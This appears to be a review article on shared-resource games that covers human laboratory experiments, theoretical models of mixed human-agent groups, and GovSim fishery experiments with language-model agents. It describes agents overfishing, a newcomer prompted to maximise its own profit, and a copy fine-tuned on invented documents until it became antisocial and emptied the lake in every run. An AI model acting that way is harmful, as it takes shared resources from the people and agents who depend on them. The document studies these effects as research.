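# People and language-model agents sharing a resource: cooperation, overuse and sustainability in mixed groups

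## Shared-resource games and who plays them

A common-pool resource is one that many can use and from which each unit taken is lost to the others. Fisheries, forests and irrigation systems are the usual examples, and *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) also includes the internet. Researchers have studied for decades how groups of people manage such resources, both in the field and in laboratory games played for money. More recently, they have had large language models, programs trained on text to respond to written prompts with more text, play these games. A mixed group of people and artificial players sharing a resource may conserve it, exhaust it, or sustain it while some members take far more than others.

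Software already competes for shared resources outside the laboratory. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point to automated crawlers that sent so much traffic to small code-hosting websites while gathering training data that some of the sites went offline. They also describe a milder case in which many AI assistants, each working for a different user, call the same online service. If too many call it too often, it slows down for everybody.

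A common-pool resource is hard to manage because it is difficult to keep users out, as with a public good such as street lighting, and what one user takes is gone for the rest, as with a private good such as bread. A user who holds back gives up everything they would otherwise have taken, but shares the benefit with everyone, including those who did not hold back. This incentive can lead to overuse, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin called "the tragedy of the commons" in 1968. Many economists and officials concluded that only an outside authority could prevent it. Ostrom disagreed. She cites many field studies in which local users made their own rules and kept a fishery or an irrigation system going for long periods, along with others in which they failed.

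### A lake with five fishers

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a fishing game built for GovSim, a simulation that tests how groups of language models manage a shared resource. Five fishers share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock, meaning the amount left at a given time, collapses to below 5 tons, the fish do not recover and the game ends.

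If a month starts with a stock of *h* tons and the fishers catch *x* tons in total, the next month starts with 2(*h* − *x*) tons, up to a maximum of 100. The stock does not shrink as long as 2(*h* − *x*) is at least *h*, so *x* can be at most half of *h*. This limit is the sustainable harvest. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons for each fisher.

If each fisher instead takes 12 tons a month, the first month's catch of 60 leaves 40 tons, which double to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the five fishers want 60 tons but take the 40 that remain, which empties the lake. Each has caught 32 tons on average, while fishers who took 10 a month would have only 30 by then. Judged by earnings alone, the overfishing group would look more successful for those three months. Over the twelve months of a full GovSim run, the restrained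 fishers get 120 tons each and the others stay at 32.

An individual fisher can gain by overfishing. Suppose everyone takes 10 tons and one fisher takes an eleventh. The lake starts the next month at 98 tons instead of 100, because the missing ton would have doubled. To bring it back to 100, the group must take 48 tons that month instead of 50. If the five split that cut evenly, the fisher who took the extra ton loses 0.4 tons, and the other four lose 1.6 tons between them.

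A single persistent overfisher is enough to empty the lake. If one member takes 12 tons every month and the other four take 10 each, the stock falls from 100 tons to 96, 88, 72 and then 40, and in the fifth month the group wants 52 tons from a lake that holds 40. The four can prevent this by compensation, a change in some members' behaviour that offsets what the others do to the resource. If they start at once, each needs to take only half a ton less per month. If they wait until the stock is down to 72 tons, the whole group has to cut its monthly catch from 52 tons to 36 just to stop the decline.

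### Four games

Researchers use several games to study cooperation, and they apply results from one game to another more freely than they should. In the fishery game, players draw on a renewable stock, so what they take now reduces what is available later.

In a public goods game, members pay into a pot that is multiplied and shared equally among all of them, whether or not they paid. With five players who have one unit each and a pot that doubles, each unit paid in returns 0.4 to every player, so the payer is 0.6 worse off and the group is one unit better off. If everyone pays, each player ends with 2. If no one pays, each keeps 1. A lone free-rider ends with 2.6 and the payers with 1.6. Within one round, the calculation is the same as for the eleventh ton of fish. But the next round starts with fresh endowments and an empty pot, so a bad round doesn't reduce what the group can earn later,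 and a group that learns slowly can still recover.

In the collective-risk dilemma, a group that misses a contribution target risks losing everything. In the original experiment, by the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues, six people received 40 euros each and could pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account in each of ten rounds, with a target of 120 euros. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeats the design, a group that fell short lost its remaining money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the version. If everyone pays 2 euros a round, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player's 40 euros are worth 36 on average at the lowest risk, 20 at the middle one and 4 at the highest, so at 90 per cent the group does better by paying. Even then, only about half the groups reached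 the target. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* recounts that contributions rose with the risk, but most groups missed the target by a small margin, so they gave up most of the money required and still faced the loss. When a player keeps money in one round, the group has more to raise in the remaining rounds, but no shared stock shrinks.

In a congestion game, an option gets worse as more players choose it, but there is no stock to exhaust. Suppose ten drivers can each take a long road that always takes 20 minutes or a short one that takes 2 minutes for every car on it. If drivers consider only their own time, they fill the short road until it is as slow as the long one, and everyone travels for 20 minutes. With five on each road, the average would be 15 minutes. Whatever the drivers choose, both roads are the same the next morning. An experiment in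 which people and language-model agents chose between two roads is a congestion game, so its results have limited relevance to a lake, where overuse can deplete the stock.

Researchers do not use the names of these games consistently. Piatti and colleagues call their fishery a type of public goods game, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* describes the collective-risk dilemma the same way. In the formal versions by Willis and colleagues, a round's payoff in the public goods and collective-risk games depends only on that round, whereas the common-pool game carries a stock forward. If every player takes the larger amount in a single round, that stock is permanently emptied.

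### How people play

Much of the later laboratory work builds on experiments that Ostrom ran with the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested communication between players, fines that players could impose on each other, and the two combined. Eight players received tokens in every round and divided them between a safe option with a fixed return and a common pool, whose yield they shared in proportion to the tokens each had put in. The group would earn most with 36 tokens in the pool, and adding more would lower its earnings. The theory of selfish players predicts that each player will put in 8, for a total of 64. Players received 10 tokens each in some groups and 25 in others, and the larger allotment left far more room for overuse.

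Ostrom's 1998 paper reports results as a share of the most a group could have gained from the pool. A negative figure means the players would have done better to leave the pool alone.

| Arrangement | Tokens per player | Share of maximum gain | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 10 | 37% | – |
| No talk, no fines | 25 | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 10 | close to 100% | 5% |
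| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fines only | 25 | 39%, wiped out by the cost of fining | – |
| One talk, then fines | 25 | 85% (69% after the cost of fining) | – |
| Group agreed on its own limit and fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Group declined to do so | 25 | 56% | 42% |

Players used talk to work out the best total, settle on a figure for everyone and scold whoever had exceeded it, without knowing who that was. Standard theory predicts that talk should change nothing, because nothing enforced the players' promises to each other. Many players also paid to fine others, which theory predicts nobody will do. They fined too often, and some of the fines look like revenge by players who had been fined themselves. The last two rows need some caution because they rest on six groups of experienced players. Four of these groups chose to make an agreement, and groups that choose to do so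 may be more cooperative to begin with.

Later work mostly supports talk and finds less support for fines. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* found that fines between players raised neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not the players could also talk, while talk helped significantly. Fines do increase cooperation in simpler games, where costs and benefits rise linearly with contributions, but that finding did not carry over to this game. A 2010 experiment by researchers at Arizona State University and Indiana University, in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens in real time, had the same result, according to the news report *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

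Behind much of this lies conditional cooperation: many people hold back if they expect others to do the same, and stop when they see that others do not. Ostrom concludes from the experiments that a substantial number of people, though not all, return the trust that others place in them. She also notes that those who would gladly cut their own use are unwilling to do it for the benefit of a crowd of free-riders. For a mixed group this is probably the most important fact about people, since it makes their restraint depend on what the other seats do. (A seat is one player's place in the game, whoever or whatever holds it.)

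The token experiments are seriously limited as a guide to the lake, however, because the pool starts afresh in every round and any harm from overuse is immediate. Other experiments give people a stock that regrows. In the experiment behind *Cooperation Is Not Enough*, groups of four harvested from a stock of at most 50 units that needed at least 5 to regenerate. They could talk face to face at any point and did not know that the game would last 14 rounds. This is about as close to the fishery as a human experiment gets. *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons* describes a harder variant, in which four anonymous players harvest tokens worth two cents each without knowing how fast the tokens regrow, and the rate changes halfway through.

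In *The emergence of cooperation from shared goals in the Systemic Sustainability Game* (Tu, D'Odorico and colleagues, 2021), students in China and the United States chose repeatedly between a modest and a high rate of extraction from a regrowing resource. When the experimenters paid each player for their own harvest, most chose the high rate and exhausted the resource. When they paid only the group with the larger total harvest, the share of players who settled on the modest rate rose from roughly 20 to about 80 per cent in China and from roughly 40 to about 60 per cent in the United States. At the extraction rates used, the paper's growth equation implies that the resource lasts only if more than a quarter of the players choose the modest rate, so these shifts greatly affect the resource. But the group payment introduced both a common goal and a rival group, and the design cannot separate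 their effects.

### How a language-model agent plays a round

A language-model agent is a player whose choices come from a large language model prompted with the rules and the history of play. In GovSim, the prompt first gives the model the role of John, a fisherman who shares a lake with Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. It also includes the lake's capacity, the monthly doubling of the fish stock, the price of a ton, and each fisherman's goal of earning the best income over many months. The date and a list of "key memories" from earlier months follow. The prompt ends with the question of how many tons John will catch, from 0 to 100, and an instruction to reason step by step and put the final figure after "Answer:".

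The model returns a passage of reasoning and a number. The surrounding software extracts the number, does the same for the other four agents, and removes all the catches together. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the software hands out the fish at random, one unit at a time. A moderator playing the mayor then announces what each fisher caught, and the agents write messages in a group chat. Afterwards, the software prompts the model to note what it should remember from the conversation and what it can infer from its notes, and can include these in later prompts as memories. The model retains nothing between calls, so last month's catches cannot affect this month's choice if the memory list omits them.

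An agent's incentives also differ from a person's. Laboratory participants are paid real money, while an agent's income is only described in the prompt, where an experimenter can change it. Willis and colleagues do roughly this when they ask the same models for strategies under "collective" and "selfish" instructions. An agent's harvest therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, and a comparison with people has to report both.

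A scripted bot is a player that follows a fixed rule, such as "take 10 tons every month" or "take what the others took on average last month", and is not run by a language model. The experimenter knows in advance what the bot will do in every situation, which makes it useful for testing how people react. It cannot bargain unless someone has written its lines, and a change in the wording of the game does not affect it. Ostrom describes a 1997 study in which Peter Deadman programmed bots with rules of thumb like those that participants in the token experiments had reported, such as putting more into the pool whenever it had just paid better than the safe option. Groups of these bots produced the same rise and fall in returns as groups of people, and the same gap between the 10-token and 25-token versions. This result is encouraging for simulation, but it also means that a match in group totals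 is weak evidence that two kinds of player decide in the same way.

Willis and colleagues use an intermediate approach, in which a model describes a strategy in plain language and then translates it into a computer program that plays all 20 rounds without consulting the model again. The program can respond to other players, but only in ways its code provides for. This approach makes groups of hundreds practical and lets a person read the strategy before it runs. However, the model cannot revise its strategy during a game, so the results do not carry over directly to agents that receive a new prompt every round.

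### Alone and together

How language models behave among themselves, how people behave among themselves, and how the two behave together are separate questions. Piatti and colleagues tested only language models in their lake game and name adding people as a promising next step. Mixed groups can't be understood by measuring each kind of player apart and averaging the results, because players react to one another.

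Suppose the lake has *K* = 2 agents among its *N* = 5 players. Each agent takes 12 tons every month whatever happens, and the three people take 10 each when they play only with other people. That behaviour in unmixed groups is consistent with each of the following outcomes in the mixed group. If the people go on taking 10 tons each, the fish run out in the fourth month. If they see the agents' catches and match them from the start, the fish run out in the third. If they cut their catch to about 8.7 tons each to save the lake, the stock stays at 100 indefinitely, but each agent earns nearly 40 per cent more than each person.

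## What theory predicts for mixed populations

If *K* agents in the five-player fishery take *a* tons each, they use up *Ka* of the 50 tons that a full lake can supply each month. The people in the remaining seats can keep the lake full only by taking

(50 − *Ka*) / (5 − *K*)

tons each. If each agent takes 14 tons instead of an even share of 10, the people have to cut back:

| Agents (*K*) | Catch per person that keeps the lake full | Cut from 10 tons | Twelve-month catch: person / agent | Catch per person that stops the decline after a month's delay |
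|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 108 / 168 | 8 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 88 / 168 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 48 / 168 | impossible |
| 4 | impossible | – | – | – |

To offset the agents' overfishing, each person must cut their catch by *K*(*a* − 10)/(5 − *K*). This cut grows faster than *K* because each agent that replaces a person adds an overfisher and removes someone who could compensate. Going from one agent to three multiplies the cut by six. Four agents together take 56 tons, so the lake shrinks even if the one remaining person stops fishing.

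The people who restrain themselves also catch the least. With three agents, a person who helps save the lake has 48 tons after a year, and each agent has 168. Restraint still leaves the people better off, because if they kept taking 10 tons each, the fish would run out in the third month and each person would have about 25 tons. Someone who cares only about their own total catch therefore has a reason to hold back, but someone who minds being exploited may refuse.

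The people also face a dilemma among themselves. With two agents fishing the lake, three people have 22 tons to divide, and if one of them keeps taking 10, the other two have 6 each. With three agents, two people have 8 tons between them, so the decline starts if either one keeps taking 10.

Delay makes this harder. If two people take 10 tons each in the first month alongside three agents, the lake starts the second month at 76 tons and can replace only 38. The agents alone take 42, so the stock would shrink even if the people took nothing that month.

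The formula works in the other direction too. If two agents take only 6 tons each, three people can take 12.7 each and the lake stays full. But the formula shows only what people would have to do to keep the lake full. Predicting their actual behaviour requires a model of how it changes. In three such models, simulated people play the same game as artificial players.

### A target that part of the group can meet

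*The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) models a one-round collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 1 unit each, and each contributes either 0.1 or nothing to a common effort. If at least three contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses everything with probability *r*. Some of the players are artificial and contribute with a fixed probability *p*. The rest are adaptive players, who stand in for people and come from a population of 100.

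The adaptive players learn by imitation. Now and then, one of them compares its average earnings with those of a player who makes the opposite choice, and it switches with a probability that rises with how much more the other player earns. At the paper's settings, that probability is about 55 per cent when the other player earns 0.1 more and about 83 per cent when the other player earns 0.8 more. One time in a hundred, the player switches without comparing. The results are averages over a very long run of this process.

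A player's contribution determines whether the group reaches the target only if exactly two others contribute. At a risk of 90 per cent, the third contributor then keeps 0.9 instead of an expected 0.1. In every other case, contributing loses the player 0.1. The adaptive players' behaviour therefore depends heavily on how much of the target the agents already cover.

With two agents and four adaptive players, groups facing a high risk nearly always reach the target, whatever the agents do, because the adaptive players contribute when the agents don't. With three of each, the adaptive players can still reach the target alone, but only if all of them contribute. At high risk, they do so when the agents rarely contribute. When the agents nearly always contribute, the adaptive players stop, and the group still succeeds. Between these extremes, groups succeed less often, because the agents contribute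 often enough that the adaptive players contribute less, but not often enough for the group to reach the target.

With four agents, the two adaptive players never pay, and success depends on the agents alone. This is because the payoff formula assumes that either all the agents in a group pay or none do. The adaptive players can't change the outcome in either case, since four payments already meet the target and two are too few. If each agent decided separately, exactly two would sometimes pay, and one more payment would then meet the target.

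Cooperative agents can also encourage adaptive players to contribute. In an earlier version of the paper, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) varied how many contributors a group of six needed. When one or three were enough, adaptive players stopped contributing once that many agents always contributed. When five were needed, cooperative agents led adaptive players to contribute more, because the agents made a difficult target achievable.

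Whether agents improve a group's chances also depends on what the group is compared with. When the risk is low, groups with agents succeed more often than groups without them, but when it is high, replacing some of six adaptive players with cooperative agents lowers the success rate. Adding agents to a group too small to reach the target can only help, if the agents sometimes contribute. In the five-seat fishery, agents replace people, so the relevant comparison is with an all-human group of the same size. Adding an agent as a sixth fisher would also have a downside, because it too would take fish from the lake.

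The model assumes that players move toward strategies that earn more and have had a long time to adjust. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment in which groups of three people and three agents succeeded no more often than all-human groups. Terrucha and colleagues see this result as some support for the model, but say that validating their conclusions requires further experiments, with human-only groups of different sizes as controls.

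### Agents that give, obey or copy

The artificial players in that model ignore what the others do. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) compares such agents with two kinds that respond to people. In its public goods game, played in groups of five, each contribution of 1 is multiplied by *r* and split equally, so the contributor gets *r*/5 back. An individual loses by contributing unless *r* is at least 5, although the group gains whenever *r* is above 1.

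The population consists of 1,024 simulated people, each with their own probability of contributing. In every generation, each person plays five games at the centre of a group of five, and agents make up a share *ρ* of the other four players. People with higher scores leave more copies of themselves in the next generation, and a small share of the copies get a new random probability. Hintze and Adami run this simulation for 10,000 generations and look for the value of *r* above which people mostly contribute.

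Agents that always contribute don't change that value. Suppose *r* is 3, and two of the four neighbours are such agents while the other two keep their money. The person in the centre gains 0.8 by contributing and 1.2 by not contributing. If all four neighbours kept their money, the figures would be −0.4 and 0. The agents make the person 1.2 better off either way, and contributing still costs 0.4. Total contributions rise by what the agents pay, and the people behave as before.

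Under another policy, each person controls how likely the agents around them are to contribute. The simulated people evolve to make their agents contribute while keeping their own money, and the threshold again stays at 5. *Can AI make society less selfish?*, Michigan State University's press release on the journal version of the study, says this made the situation worse. In the 2024 paper, however, the agents add to the pot without changing people's willingness to contribute.

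This outcome depends on the model's assumption that an agent pays for its own contribution and its owner pays nothing. If the agent spent its owner's money, each unit contributed would return *r*/5 to the owner, the same as if the owner had contributed it directly. A selfish owner would then have no reason to let the agent contribute when *r* is below 5.

Only mimicry changes people's behaviour. Here the agents copy the person in the centre, so someone who contributes brings 4*ρ* further contributions along on average. In return for a cost of 1, that person gets *r*(1 + 4*ρ*)/5 back. In a group of *k* + 1 players, contributing therefore pays when

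*r* ≥ (*k* + 1) / (*ρk* + 1).

With *k* = 4, the threshold is 5 if none of the four neighbours are agents, 2.5 if one is, and 1.67 if two are. If all four are agents, the threshold is 1 and the dilemma disappears. The simulations match the formula. A selfish person now contributes, because keeping the money would lead the agents to keep theirs.

The formula assumes that the agents all copy one person. A real group usually has several people, and mimicry then still helps, but much less than the formula suggests. Suppose a group has two agents and three people, and each agent copies a person chosen at random. Each person's contribution then leads to two-thirds of an extra contribution on average, instead of two. The return on a contribution becomes *r*/3, so the threshold rises from 1.67 to 3. In general, under this rule, the threshold equals the number of people in the group.

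Hintze and Adami list other limitations. Their agents copy without error, which real agents could not do, and people respond to emotions and social norms as well as payoffs. They also warn that their simulation links what an agent does directly to what a person does, while language models work in more complicated ways.

### Agents scattered through a network

In the models so far, anyone can end up in a group with anyone else. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, PNAS, 2026) models people and agents on a network where they interact only with their neighbours. A person who cooperates pays a cost *c* to give each neighbour a benefit *b*. Agents occupy a random share of the positions. Neutral agents give their neighbours nothing. Tit-for-tat agents give a cooperator *b* − *c*, the amount that person would have earned from another cooperator,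 and give a defector nothing.

At each step, one randomly chosen person copies the behaviour of a neighbour, with a slight bias towards neighbours who earn more. In the main version of the model, people copy only other people, so the agents influence them by changing what each behaviour earns.

In one of the paper's worked examples, each position has four neighbours and the benefit is 3.5 times the cost. The paper's formula then gives a long-run cooperation rate among people of about 42 per cent without any agents. This rate rises above half once tit-for-tat agents hold about 5 per cent of the positions, or once neutral agents hold about 17 per cent. It peaks at about 78 per cent with tit-for-tat agents and about 56 per cent with neutral agents, in both cases when agents hold between 40 and 50 per cent of the positions, and falls again beyond that.

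Even neutral agents help cooperation up to a point, because they separate people from one another. Defectors then have fewer cooperators to exploit, and small clusters of cooperators survive more easily. With too many agents, people have hardly any human neighbours to copy, so cooperation cannot spread, and the cooperation rate drifts back towards the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The exact results hold only when earnings have a very slight effect on whom people copy, and the outcome can depend on this assumption. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (2024) found that, in populations where anyone can meet anyone, always-cooperating bots raised cooperation among ordinary players only when imitation was weak. Fu and colleagues themselves call for research on stronger effects of earnings.

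The main model also uses a fixed network, but an experiment with people suggests that the choice of partners is important. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, added scripted bots to some of 64 networks with 1,024 participants in total. Bots that intervened in people's choice of partners raised cooperation from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent, and did better than bots that played tit-for-tat.

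The best share of agents in this model should not be applied to a fishery, because it comes from separating neighbours in a network. Five fishers on one lake all affect each other, wherever the agents are placed. If two of the five are agents, they make up 40 per cent of the players, which falls in the model's favourable range only by coincidence.

### Taking the models to the lake

Because the models use different games, they make different predictions about agents that always cooperate. In Hintze and Adami's game, a person who contributes loses the same amount whatever the others do. In the collective-risk game, a person gains by contributing only when their contribution determines whether the group meets its target.

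The lake is closer to the collective-risk game. Because the lake holds at most 100 tons, a ton left in the water adds to next month's stock only if fewer than 50 tons remain after fishing. Suppose two agents take 6 tons each and three people take 10 each. That leaves 58 tons, 8 more than the lake needs to refill. The people could each take up to about 12.7 tons without reducing next month's stock, so taking more when agents hold back can be sensible management. It becomes dangerous if people misjudge how much the agents will leave, as the adaptive players do in groups with three agents.

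Mimicry looks much less attractive on a lake than in a public goods game. If three people take 12 tons of fish each and two agents copy them, the fish run out in the third month. If the agents take 7 tons each instead, the lake stays full, although the people earn more than the agents and have no reason to change. In a public goods game, copying a selfish person reduces the group's earnings for one round, and the threat of being copied may improve later rounds. On a lake, copying uses up the stock it is meant to protect, unless people respond quickly.

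The prediction that people compensate for uncooperative agents also conflicts with much of what researchers know about people. Conditional cooperators of the kind Ostrom describes would take more when agents take more, while the adaptive players do the opposite at high risk. A group might contain some people who compensate and others who match the agents, and those who compensate would then have to make up for both the agents and the people who match them.

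Another weakness is how the simulated people learn. They copy successful players over thousands of generations or comparisons, whereas a real person might be deciding what to do in the fifth month of a twelve-month game. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports that human cooperation in such games typically starts at 55 to 70 per cent, falls to between 20 and 40 per cent after about 20 rounds, and stays there. Simulated players who imitated others tended either to stop cooperating altogether or to settle at a higher rate than they started with. According to *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation* (2014), people in network experiments acted as if copying their best-earning neighbour at most about 70 per cent of the time.

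In *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024), simulated conditional cooperators learn during the game by comparing what they earn with what they hope to earn, rather than by imitating others. One artificial agent plays among them and also learns, trying to draw them into cooperating through its own contributions. This setup is closer to a laboratory session, although the people are still simulated and the game is a public goods game.

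None of the three main models has a stock that can run out. Vahmian and Paarporn (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games*, include one, though their model has no artificial players. One population responds to the state of the resource, while "greedy" populations always end up consuming at a high rate. Let *θ* be the rate at which low consumers in the responsive population restore the resource, *α* the rate at which its high consumers deplete it, and *ᾱ* the total depletion by the greedy populations. The resource is steady when the share of low consumers in the responsive population is

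(*α* + *ᾱ*) / (*α* + *θ*).

With *α* = 1 and *θ* = 3, a quarter of the responsive population must be low consumers if there is no greedy population. The required share rises to half when greedy depletion is 1, three-quarters when it is 2, and everyone when it is 3. Above 3, the resource declines towards zero whatever the responsive population does, which matches the impossible rows of the fishery table. Unlike in the fishery, the required share rises linearly, because greedy populations are added to the responsive one, whereas agents in the fishery replace people.

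Even a responsive population large enough to sustain the resource can fail to do so. It succeeds only if conserving becomes rewarding enough as the resource gets scarce, and greedy depletion makes this condition harder to meet. In the model, a late change of behaviour can still restore the resource because the resource approaches zero without reaching it, whereas a collapse in the lake fishery is permanent.

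Vahmian and Paarporn also let the leaders of the greedy populations choose how much to extract. Each leader's payoff is the extraction rate times the remaining resource, so a leader who depletes the resource earns nothing. At an equilibrium, no leader would gain by being the only one to change extraction rate. There is exactly one equilibrium in which all the leaders extract equally and the resource survives. As the number of greedy populations grows, the resource level at that equilibrium falls, though not always to zero.

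Most of the artificial players in these models follow fixed rules, such as taking 14 tons whatever happens. A language-model agent reads the history of play and may lower its catch as the stock shrinks, or raise it to get its share before the fish are gone. Fu and colleagues ran additional simulations with language-model agents and again found a minimum and a best number of them. But those agents follow assigned policies, such as always cooperating or being slow to punish, and their neighbours are simulated players that imitate others. If people and agents both adjust, each may rely on the other to cut back, or both may cut back at once and leave fish uncaught.

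## How groups made up only of language models use a shared resource

When a person joins a group of language-model agents, the agents already use the shared resource in a particular way. Researchers have measured how such groups manage a resource on their own, and what happens when one agent behaves differently from the rest. The second kind of experiment is closest in structure to a person joining, although the agent that behaves differently is still a language model.

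### Scoring a game on the lake

In GovSim, the agents talk only after seeing each other's catches, so they make their first catch before any discussion. Piatti and colleagues score the twelve-month runs on six measures. The table shows these measures for three groups of five fishers who try to catch the same amount every month.

| Measure | Definition | All take 10 tons | All take 12 tons | Two take 12, three take 8.7 |
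|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Last month that begins with more than 5 tons | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Survival rate | Share of runs that last all 12 months | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Total gain | One member's catch over the whole run, in tons | 120 | 32 on average | 144 or 104 |
| Efficiency | The group's catch as a share of the 600 tons the lake can sustain | 100% | 27% | 100% |
| Equality | 100% minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality | 100% | about 100% | 92% |
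| Over-usage | Share of catches above an equal share of the sustainable harvest | 0% | 100% | 40% |

A group can have a high equality score even when its members' catches differ widely. In the last group, two members catch nearly 40 per cent more than each of the others, and the group still scores 92 per cent. If three agents take 14 tons a month each and two people keep the lake full by taking 4 each, each agent catches three and a half times as much as each person over the year, and equality is 76 per cent. The score also doesn't show who got less, so results for mixed groups need to list the gains of people and agents separately.

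With over-usage, the problem is that the published formula doesn't fit the reported scores. The formula compares each member's catch with the sustainable harvest of the whole group, so on a full lake only a catch above 50 tons would count. But *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reports an over-usage of 100 per cent for groups whose five members each took 20 tons. The software apparently counts catches above an equal share of the sustainable harvest, and the table follows that reading.

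### The 2024 result and what came after

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models, each in groups of five copies. Besides the fishery, the agents played two games with the same arithmetic, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners share a river. Each model played each game five times, for a total of 15 runs. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, lasting the full twelve months in 8 runs, a survival rate of 53.3 per cent. Claude 3 Opus lasted in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The smaller models usually emptied the resource in the first month or two.

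Piatti and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the agents' inability to work out how a large catch affects the group later. Survival was much better when the prompt included "universalization", a reminder of what would happen if everybody acted the same way. In the replication, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B lasted the full twelve months in every run with this reminder, compared with one or two months without it. But the reminder also includes the group's sustainable harvest, so it may help more by doing a calculation for the agents than by appealing to their morals.

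Conversation helps too. Allowing the agents to talk reduced over-usage by 21 per cent, and 62 per cent of what they said was negotiation.

Curvo and colleagues later ran only the fishery, three times per model, and groups of GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 lasted twelve months every time, compared with the earlier survival rate of 53 per cent. This doesn't contradict the 2024 figures, because the models had also done better in the fishery than in the other two games. However, the GPT-4o groups caught only 71 of a possible 120 tons per member, so they preserved the fish stock partly by catching much less than it could sustain.

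*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025), a second replication, added models trained to reason at length before they answer. These did better than general-purpose models of similar size but used more computation. Older models benefited greatly from an explicit limit in the prompt, while newer ones coped better with a limit that was only implied.

By 2026, an open model small enough for a university team to retrain could manage the lake. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) gave Qwen3-32B some extra training in using software tools, to reduce answers in the wrong format, and then ran five groups of it. All five reached month twelve. About half the runs with OLMo-3.1-32B, another open model of about the same size, still collapsed.

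A model that manages the lake well may not manage other shared resources well. Curvo and colleagues also recast the fishery as a household whose members must remove accumulating trash, keeping the same mathematical structure. Most models that had failed on the lake kept the house livable for twelve months, including GPT-4o-mini, which had emptied the lake in the first month. Some household groups discussed taking turns, which the fishing groups never did. The baseline behavior of a group that a person joins therefore depends on both the model and the scenario.

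### One member who differs

Three studies put an unusual member into a group that might otherwise have sustained the resource. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents play for three months, then added a newcomer whose prompt told it to maximise its own profit and disregard the welfare of others. The newcomer had seen none of the earlier play. Curvo and colleagues grouped GPT-4o-mini with stronger models in several proportions.

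Kumar and colleagues changed the model itself by training copies of Qwen3-32B on about 12,000 invented articles, reports and forum threads describing how people use AI chatbots. A "prosocial" copy was trained on documents in which most users want to help others, and an "antisocial" copy on documents in which most want to exploit them. One of these copies was then among the group's five agents from the first month, with the same instructions as the other four.

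| Group | Runs | Lasted 12 months | Mean survival, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GPT-4o | 15 | 8 | 9.3 |
| 4 GPT-4o, then a greedy newcomer | 15 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 3 | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 5 Qwen3-32B | 5 | 5 | 12.0 |
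| 4 Qwen3-32B, 1 prosocial copy | 15 | 14 | 11.7 |
| 4 Qwen3-32B, 1 antisocial copy | 15 | 0 | 3.7 |

The first two rows combine results from the fishery, the pasture and the river, and the rest cover only the fishery. According to the replication's methods section, new experiments had five runs each, but the results for its mixed groups are consistent with three, so those five rows are based on very little data.

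The greedy newcomer's effect on survival is uncertain. The drop from 8 surviving groups out of 15 to 5 out of 15 could easily be chance, though average gain also fell by almost half, from 66 to 35 units. In one run that Piatti and colleagues describe, the newcomer took a very large first harvest, then reduced its harvest to the group's level after the other four brought up the issue in discussion.

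GPT-4o-mini could also be persuaded through conversation. In one exchange, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3 proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and the GPT-4o-mini agent admitted that its 20 tons had been too much and accepted. But the first month's catch, taken before any discussion, had already reduced the stock. If every GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20 tons in the first month and every other agent takes 10, the lake starts the second month at 80 tons with one GPT-4o-mini agent in the group, 60 with two, 40 with three and 20 with four. The steep decline down the DeepSeek rows may be due more to this early overfishing than to any later failure of persuasion.

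The limit the agents tend to agree on, ten tons each, is sustainable when the lake is full but too high once the stock has fallen. When the lake holds 80 tons, each agent can sustainably take only 8. A group that takes 60 tons in the first month and 50 in every later month runs out of fish in the fourth, which is close to the 3.7 months that the GPT-4-turbo groups lasted. According to Curvo and colleagues, the stronger agents took less than their share when necessary to prevent a collapse. This is compensation as the theoretical models define it. The DeepSeek-V3 groups compensated successfully for one overfisher, but the GPT-4-turbo groups did not.

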